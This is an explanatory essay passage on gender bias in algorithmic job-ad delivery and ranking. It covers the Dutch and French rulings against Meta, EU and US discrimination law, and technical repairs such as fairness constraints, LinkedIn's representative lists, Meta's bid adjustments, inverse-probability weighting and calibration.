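Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, petitioned the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2023 over alleged gender and age discrimination by Meta. In *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira called the advertising algorithm a "black box" because Meta does not publish how it works.

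Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta had argued the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). She also says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, gender, interests and location. Platforms justify this, she says, by saying that advertisers want to reach people likely to click.

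In opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025, the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination on grounds of gender but did not find age discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute classed the display of job advertisements as a service, which brought Meta's Irish subsidiary under Dutch equal-treatment law. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of discrimination, and held that Meta had not rebutted it.

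MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes how an algorithm that learns from users' clicks can build a biased profile of them and reinforce stereotypes unless someone monitors it. The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm stereotyped people and take measures to neutralise the effect. Because the algorithm learned from clicks, Meta had to check its system and could not use its users' behaviour to excuse the result.

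Meta has a better argument than Pan Am in one respect, because the clicks on job advertisements come from the job seekers themselves, whereas the preferences of Pan Am's passengers kept other people out of a job. If a woman has ignored fifty mechanic advertisements, Facebook has some reason to stop showing them to her. Her lack of interest is a much weaker reason to stop showing them to another woman, who has never seen one. Meta's admission about gender is relevant to this second case. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto's report for CNN, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping via the algorithm."

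The Institute ruled against Meta, which had not shown that it was monitoring the problem. The opinion leaves open whether clicks could have justified the skew if Meta had produced good evidence that its deliveries matched each person's own interests.

The Institute said Meta should revise the algorithm, but its opinion isn't legally binding. Dotto reports that a court that heard the dispute would have to consider the Institute's findings. She also quotes a Dutch lawyer, Anton Ekker, who said the opinion could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm.

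### The French decision

The Défenseur des droits, France's equality watchdog, reached a similar result on 10 October 2025, after Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures filed a complaint that used Global Witness's tests. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The Défenseur called this indirect discrimination on the basis of sex.

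That wording could also describe direct discrimination. Breeze had no data on its users' ethnicity, so its ranking rule at least looked neutral, but Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of its algorithm's inputs. A complainant could reasonably argue that a system discriminates directly if it shows a woman fewer mechanic jobs because she is a woman. Both bodies classified the conduct as indirect discrimination, which a company has more room to justify.

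NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, which carries a Reuters report, says the Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave them three months. The Défenseur can publish a special report if a company ignores its recommendations, and can submit its views to a court, but it can't impose a fine. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

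The three months ended in January 2026. Bannor's interview, published in October 2026, mentions no fine, court judgment or change to the delivery algorithm after either decision. She called the Dutch opinion a precedent and said it was the first time an equality body had confirmed that a large technology company has such a duty of care. The precedent has persuasive force, but neither decision has shown that an equality body can make Meta change its software.

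### Where the explanation matters

The idea behind both decisions came partly from the United States. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* traces indirect discrimination to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and had not been shown to relate to job performance. The Court held that the company's intentions were irrelevant to this kind of claim.

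Lütz (2026) gives two modern examples in *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*. A company might hire only developers who are at least 1.75 metres tall, or use software that lowers an applicant's "talent score" for part-time work, family leave and low past salaries. Neither rule mentions sex, but both would exclude more women than men.

EU law on sex discrimination at work sets out roughly these steps:

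1. A neutral-looking practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage.
2. The practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim.
3. It must be a suitable way to achieve that aim.
4. It must also be necessary, so a less harmful method that works about as well defeats the defence.

The complainant has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate, or that the practice was justified. Shifting the burden of proof helps when one log fits several explanations, because the company holds the data and can run experiments that an outsider can't.

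None of the steps requires intention. The origin of the skew doesn't affect whether women were at a disadvantage, but it matters once the company tries to justify the practice. If the company says it only learned what users click, the evidence may contradict it. When Lambrecht and Tucker ran their careers advertisement, women clicked more often than men but saw it less, so a defence based on clicks would have failed on the facts. If price caused the gap, the company would have to argue that saving money justified the practice. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an employer can't justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

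If clicks did cause the gap, the platform's aim matters. Helping people find jobs they want is a legitimate aim, but keeping job seekers in occupations typical of their sex is not. Hasty clicks also weaken the argument for suitability, because they may be poor evidence of which jobs someone would apply for after some thought.

Necessity is often the hardest step for the company. In an invented example, men click on a mechanic advertisement 2% of the time and women 1.2%. An audience of 900 men and 100 women produces about 19 clicks, about one of them from a woman. An audience of 500 men and 500 women produces 16 clicks, six of them from women. With the equal audience, the platform loses about a sixth of its clicks, and five times as many women click.

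A court might accept that loss as necessary for equal access, or might look for a method that causes a smaller loss. Facebook could, for example, use a person's own searches for garage work and ignore her gender. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Meta adopted a bid-adjusting system to settle a US housing-ads case. It would also have to explain why it could not use that system in Europe.

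The most favourable explanation for a platform is that a discriminatory ranking reflects a preference its users actually hold, because the ranking then serves them as intended. Even then, the company has to show that it could not have served them nearly as well with less harm to the excluded group, which is a stricter test than predicting clicks accurately.

### The American retreat

American law has a similar structure. A worker who brings a disparate-impact claim under Title VII must show that a particular practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Congress wrote these rules into the statute in 1991.

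On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate-impact parts of laws. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in a memo to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, a separate part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money.

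A president can't repeal Title VII by executive order, so workers can still bring these claims in court themselves. In May 2025, a few weeks after the order, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a disparate-impact claim together under federal age discrimination law. States can also enforce their own laws.

The loss of federal enforcement may still matter a great deal for job advertisements. A woman who never saw a vacancy usually doesn't know she missed it and can't easily find out who did see it, but an agency can demand records. HCAMag notes that the EEOC had earlier listed technology used to target job advertisements among its enforcement priorities, including systems that "adversely impact protected groups".

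The order does not affect claims of intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. A platform that uses gender as an input may face such a claim even if nobody at the company wanted to disadvantage women, and the reasoning in *Diaz* would count against a defence based on customer preference. A platform that deletes the gender field but keeps close proxies for it is harder to challenge without a disparate impact claim.

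The EU's AI Act adds duties that don't depend on a complaint. It treats systems for placing targeted job advertisements as high-risk, and Lütz says it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to prevent it. These duties were not yet in force in October 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had moved the first high-risk deadline to 2 December 2027.

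### A standard that neither designers nor users set

The forgetful, indifferent and partisan designers at the three imagined recruiting companies would all face the same claim of indirect discrimination, because women lost the same exposure at each company. The partisan designer might also face a claim of intentional discrimination. None could defend themselves by showing that recruiters had thought carefully about their preference for men and stood by it. The law therefore sets a standard independent of both designer and user, although its effect depends on someone being able and willing to enforce it.

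Under this standard, a court's ruling on a list with 40% women could depend on whether the company can justify the gap. The law also doesn't protect everyone who loses exposure. The EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising, so a novelist whose books a recommender ranks low may have no claim under it, even if a job seeker in a similar position would have one under employment law.

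## Which repair fits which explanation

A company that wants to close a gap in exposure, or is legally required to, must decide what to change. It could add the missing value to the objective, correct what the recommender learns from clicks, undo the skew that the system adds, or redesign the page where users choose. These repairs act on different parts of the gap, so one that works well at one company may do almost nothing at another.

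### Adding the missing value

The most direct repair is to write the value into the objective. A recruiting site could still pick the candidates with the highest predicted value, but require women to fill a minimum share of the places:

maximise the sum of xᵢ × vᵢ, subject to (women shown) ≥ m × K

Here vᵢ is candidate i's predicted value, such as the chance of a click, and xᵢ is 1 if the site shows the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. K is the number of places and m is the minimum share. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, λ, on falling short of the minimum. The site then shows the K candidates with the highest values of

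vᵢ + λ × wᵢ

where wᵢ is 1 for women and 0 for men. The requirement therefore works as a bonus for every woman. The bonus is zero if the list already meets the minimum, and otherwise just large enough to meet it.

Suppose a screen has four places, the best men score 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the best women score 7.5, 6.5, 5 and 4. Without a requirement, the list contains one woman. To include two, the site replaces the man who scores 7 with the woman who scores 6.5, which takes a bonus just above 0.5. To include three, it must also replace the man who scores 8 with the woman who scores 5, which takes a bonus just above 3. The bonus needed reflects the predicted value lost in filling the last required place, and that loss rises with the minimum.

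Some very unequal lists can be repaired with little loss of clicks. In the earlier example, every man had a 5.1% chance of a click and every woman 5.0%, so men filled the screen. A screen with five men and five women would get about 1% fewer expected clicks than the all-male one.

### LinkedIn's representative lists

A rule that sets only the number of women in a list could leave them all at the bottom. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn avoided this in its search tool for recruiters. For each search, the software finds the share of women among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria, then aims for that share at every depth of the list, rounding to whole people. If 40% of the qualified candidates are women, the first three results must include at least one woman, the first five at least two, and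 the first ten at least four.

The software fills the list from the top. If either sex is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that sex. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose sex hasn't reached its maximum.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received the new lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In a typical search, the sex furthest below its target share of the top 100 places had about 77% of that share before the change and about 99% with the new method. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by no more than 1%. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users of the tool.

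Those results suggest that many of the candidates who swapped places were similarly likely to get a reply, though they don't show whether more women got jobs. The target also doesn't correct for any bias in the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter asks for an unbroken work history and only 20% of the people who have one are women, a list with 20% women counts as representative.

Geyik and colleagues chose to rearrange the finished list rather than retrain the model, partly because that method works with any model. They describe it as a fail-safe that can complement efforts to remove bias from the data or the training. Used alone, it does not change the model's predictions.

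### Meta's bid adjustments

Meta's Variance Reduction System applies a similar bonus in an advertising auction. Meta built it to settle a complaint that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, a court approved the settlement in June 2022. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

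Imana and colleagues explain that the system compares two shares for each ad. One is a group's share of the ad's views so far. The other is the group's share of all ad views, from any advertiser, among the ad's target audience in the past 30 days. With two groups, the *variance* (the settlement's term) is the difference between these shares. If women account for 50% of the audience's ad views over those 30 days but 40% of this ad's views, the variance is 10%. The system tries to reduce the variance by scaling the advertiser's bid up or down for each person who might see the ad.

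In the earlier auction example, a shop bid 40 cents per thousand views by women, and the bid for the careers ad was about 33 cents. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the second bid to about 43 cents, so the careers ad would win. But if the website pays for the higher bid from a fixed budget, it will buy fewer views.

The settlement doesn't require equal exposure. Its baseline gives more weight to people who already see many ads, so a group that sees fewer ads of every kind gets a lower target. The settlement also allows some ads to miss the target. For estimated race, 80.1% of housing ads with at least 300 views had to have a variance of at most 10%, and 56.8% a variance of at most 5%. In one reporting period, Guidehouse, the firm that reviews Meta's compliance, put the actual figures at 81.3% and 58.8%. In its first report, Guidehouse found no difference between Meta's calculations and its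 own. But Meta supplied the data, so Guidehouse could check the arithmetic more reliably than who was actually shown the ads.

Imana and colleagues found ways to meet these targets without helping many people. The targets count views, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give large and small ads equal weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still have 81% of its ads within the limit. The researchers don't claim that Meta has done this.

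They also tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta would adjust its bids. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% for every unadjusted ad and below 10% for every adjusted ad. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average delivery of the adjusted ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were.

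The adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad that would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black users and women, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less. Reducing a gap without helping anyone is known as levelling down. Competition from other advertisers may have affected individual comparisons, since the two ads in each pair went to separate audiences. The loss seems avoidable, because a different method, which split an ad's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

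Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in 2023, according to the company's own account, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). In a small test by Imana and colleagues, the system had less effect with those labels than with the housing label. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without adjustment. This fell to about 43% with the housing label, close to the estimated baseline of 42%, but only to 55% to 60% with a job or credit label. The settlement's targets bind Meta only for housing ads.

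The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Meta's latest update on the page is from December 2023, and the department last revised its summary in January 2025, so neither shows whether Meta has kept the system running since that date.

### When fairness costs users little

*User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) studies what users lose when a platform has to give items fair exposure, and how that loss depends on the diversity of their preferences. If preferences are diverse enough, the loss can be small or zero.

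Suppose a site shows one candidate to each of ten recruiters and must show Ann to at least five of them. If every recruiter values Bob at 10 and Ann at 6, the rule lowers the total value from 100 to 80. If five recruiters prefer Ann just as strongly, the site would have shown her to those five anyway, so the rule doesn't lower the total. If only three prefer Ann, the site must show her to two recruiters who prefer Bob, and the total falls by 8.

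The loss is smaller still if the site can find two recruiters who only slightly prefer Bob. The paper credits Liu and Burke with a similar observation, that a platform can reduce the loss by recommending less-preferred items to users whose preferences are weaker. But the platform has to know who those users are. If it mistakes a recruiter's strong preference for a weak one, that recruiter will lose more than the platform expects.

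A small average loss can also fall on a few people. In the version where everyone prefers Bob, five recruiters lose nothing and the other five lose 40% of their value. The paper therefore measures the downside of fairness to items by its effect on fairness among users. LinkedIn's figures for messages are averages, so they don't show how the effects varied between recruiters.

### Correcting the signal

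A requirement to show more women doesn't improve the platform's understanding of what recruiters want. Agan and colleagues, whose experiments linked hasty choices to bias, suggest a way to correct the predictions themselves. The platform asks a small sample of users how much they value certain items, then trains a second model to predict where their answers differ from their behaviour:

corrected score = predicted clicks + predicted (preference − clicks)

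Suppose recruiters click on 6% of profiles without a career break and 4% of profiles with one. When the site asks a sample of them to consider the same profiles carefully, they say they want to see 6% of those without a break and 5.5% of those with one. The second model learns to add 1.5 percentage points to any profile with a career break. This helps both men and women who have taken a break, and it helps women more if they are more likely to have taken one.

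The site can make this correction without knowing anyone's sex. Agan and colleagues point out that a recommender can be biased against a group only if its data at least partly reveal who belongs to the group. The second model can use the same data to find the bias.

This example uses clean percentages, but a real survey might ask recruiters to rate profiles from 1 to 7, and someone would then have to decide how many points correspond to an extra click. The method also treats any difference between an answer and a click as an error in the click, even if the recruiter was only being polite in the survey. Agan and colleagues propose the correction but don't test it.

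They also suggest comparing behaviours that people give different amounts of thought, such as opening a profile and sending a message. As a simplified example, suppose recruiters' true interest in women candidates is 50 on some scale. Haste lowers the interest they show by 40% when they open profiles and by 10% when they write messages, so the platform observes 30 and 45. If the platform knows those percentages, it can work back to 50.

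If the platform doesn't know how much haste reduces profile views and messages, the same two observations allow other answers. True interest could be 45, with haste removing a third of it from profile views and nothing from messages. It could also be 60, with haste removing half from profile views and a quarter from messages. A survey can show that people write messages more carefully than they open profiles, but the platform would need more than that to choose between 45 and 60.

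### Removing the skew that the system adds

Correcting clicks for haste won't help much if the platform has misread them because its earlier lists showed some candidates more often than others. Suppose recruiters would click on 6% of men and 4% of women if the site showed both equally, so that women would get 40% of the clicks. If women instead get 20% of the views, then in 10,000 views men appear 8,000 times and get 480 clicks, while women appear 2,000 times and get 80. Women therefore get only 14% of the logged clicks.

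Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the chance that the platform would show that item. Here the chances are 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women:

men: 480 ÷ 0.8 = 600

women: 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400

Women's share is now 40%, as it would be under equal exposure. A real platform would use a separate probability for each appearance and would need to allow for position, since people may not scroll to the end of a list.

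The method becomes unreliable when the probabilities are small. If the platform shows a candidate once in a thousand searches, a single click counts as a thousand, so one accidental click can greatly change the estimate. If it never shows her, there are no clicks to reweight. Engineers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the original bias.

Random exploration, which works like the random-exposure test described earlier, supplies some of the missing data if the platform records the probability of each choice. Its main benefit comes later, when the model learns from better data, because it has little direct effect on exposure. If half the candidates are women and the site randomises one place in twenty, those places give women only 2.5% of the total exposure.

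Better estimates still don't guarantee a better list, because sorting by accurate click rates can leave one group off the screen. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, addressed this problem in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). If someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, he argues, their recommendations should be about 70% romance and 30% action. His method chooses the list that maximises

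(1 − λ) × total predicted value − λ × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the mix of genres on the list differs from the mix in the user's history, and λ sets how much weight the mismatch gets.

A recruiting site could use the same method with men and women in place of genres. If it calibrated its lists to the corrected clicks, women would receive 40% of the exposure. If it used the raw log, they would receive 14%, less than the 20% they had before the repair, and another round of learning from raw clicks would reduce that to 10%. Calibration therefore depends on first removing the effect of earlier lists from the clicks.

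### Changing what users can choose

A platform can also change the setting in which people choose. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, announced in June 2020 that it would remove its ethnicity filter. Such a change doesn't require the company to estimate anyone's preferences, but it can work poorly alongside a recommender that keeps learning from those preferences.

Suppose 100 people use a dating app, and 20 of them have set a filter that hides dark-skinned users. The other 80 like 10% of the dark-skinned profiles they see, and the 20 would like 2% if they saw any. If every user sees a given dark-skinned person's profile unless a filter hides it, removing the filter raises that person's views by 25%, from 80 to 100, but raises their expected likes by only 5%, from 8 to 8.4.

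The average like rate also drops, from 10% to 8.4%. An app that ranks profiles by their average like rate may then show dark-skinned users less often to everyone, including people who never used the filter. To prevent this, the app could stop treating the new rejections as evidence about what other users want.

Other changes to the setting aim to reduce hasty choices. A recruiting site could show experience before names and photographs, or ask recruiters to compare candidates before contacting anyone. If recruiters then make choices closer to the ones they would stand by, the platform has less to correct. A redesign could also change what recruiters want on reflection, which complicates any comparison with their earlier preferences.

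### Three gaps of 30 points

The three cases from the earlier accounting show how much the cause of a gap matters. In each, the designer wants women to receive 50% of the exposure, but the system gives them 20%. The table assumes that every repair works perfectly and doesn't change people's preferences.

| Main cause of the gap | Now | After removing system-added skew | After also correcting the signal | With a 50% requirement | Points by which 50% overrides considered preferences |
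|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 20% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| Disagreement | 20% | 21% | 22% | 50% | 28 |
| Misreporting | 20% | 22% | 49% | 50% | 1 |

If the system caused most of the gap, removing its effect raises women's share by 20 points. Removing it adds one point in the disagreement case and two in the misreporting case. In either of those cases, a company could spend a year on random exploration and find its lists almost unchanged.

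Correcting the signal helps most in the misreporting case, where it adds 27 points. Slowing recruiters down might achieve some of this without a second model. When the gap comes mostly from disagreement, neither repair brings women's share above 22%, because that is what recruiters would choose after thinking it over. The company then has to decide whether to override them.

### When a repair makes things worse

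A repair aimed at the wrong cause can strengthen the preference that people object to. Calibration is designed to keep recommendations in proportion to a user's tastes. If 30% of the films someone watches are action, calibration prevents romance from taking over the list. If 90% of the candidates a recruiter chooses are men, even under neutral exposure, calibration produces a list that is 90% men and counts as well calibrated.

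Learning preferences more accurately has a similar risk. Suppose that in the disagreement case half the recruiters want lists with 40% women and the other half want 4%. A system that knows only the average gives everyone 22%, while a more accurate one gives each recruiter the share they want. Women's total exposure doesn't change, but half the recruiters now see hardly any women. If those recruiters have the best jobs to offer, women are worse off.

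Correcting the signal can even lower a group's share of recommendations. If recruiters click on more women than they would choose on reflection, the corrected system will show fewer women. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the company set out to serve recruiters or to treat candidates equally.

In the misreporting case, a 50% requirement can hide the bad signal. It raises women's share to 50% at once, so the company may see no reason to investigate further. But the requirement only sets how many women appear. The model still uses hasty clicks to choose them, so it may favour those who fit a recruiter's stereotype of the job. The same predictions may also feed the site's e-mail alerts and its list of similar candidates, where the requirement might not apply. And if recruiters' haste also works against older applicants, a rule about sex won't help them, whereas a survey-based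 correction might.

### Is a single requirement enough?

If a 50% requirement always produces 50%, finding the cause of a disparity may seem unnecessary. A company could adopt the rule and check its lists without settling the argument about preferences. Meta's system, for example, reduced the racial variance in the test ads without establishing whether prices, pictures or past clicks had caused it.

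The objection is right about exposure. Where a rule demands equal exposure, the company may need such a requirement whatever the cause, and women would lose interviews if it waited for research. But the requirement doesn't show who bears the burden of the change, and clicks alone are a misleading measure of that burden. Under neutral exposure, women receive 21% of recruiters' clicks in the disagreement case and 22% in the misreporting case, so a 50% requirement seems to go against recruiters' wishes by 29 and 28 points. Measured against what recruiters would want on reflection, the gaps are 28 points and 1 point, respectively.

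The difference could decide whether the company keeps the rule. Suppose an experiment finds that recruiters click less often when half the list is women. If recruiters disagree with the rule, the drop may reflect a real loss to them, which the company must weigh against fairness to candidates. If their clicks misreport what they want, they may be getting almost exactly the lists they would choose with more time. A manager who took the drop as evidence of dissatisfaction in either case might abandon a rule that recruiters would have supported.

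The cause of the gap also affects how long the requirement must supply most of the increase in women's share. If the system caused most of the gap, the company can fix how it learns and ranks, and the requirement then needs to add only 5 points. If recruiters disagree with the designer, their considered preferences still leave women's share 28 points short, and it will drop to 22% when someone switches the requirement off.

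A company also needs a different justification in each case. When it removes skew that its own software added, it is correcting its own conduct. When recruiters' clicks don't reflect what they want, it can say that the new lists are closer to what they would choose themselves, if it has evidence of this. When recruiters knowingly prefer men, that statement would be false, and the company has to defend overriding them. Employment law or an employer's promise of equal treatment can give it the authority to do so. A bookseller who wants half of every list to be novels by women may have no such law or promise to rely on, and would have to persuade readers that the rule is worth having even if the lists match their tastes less closely.
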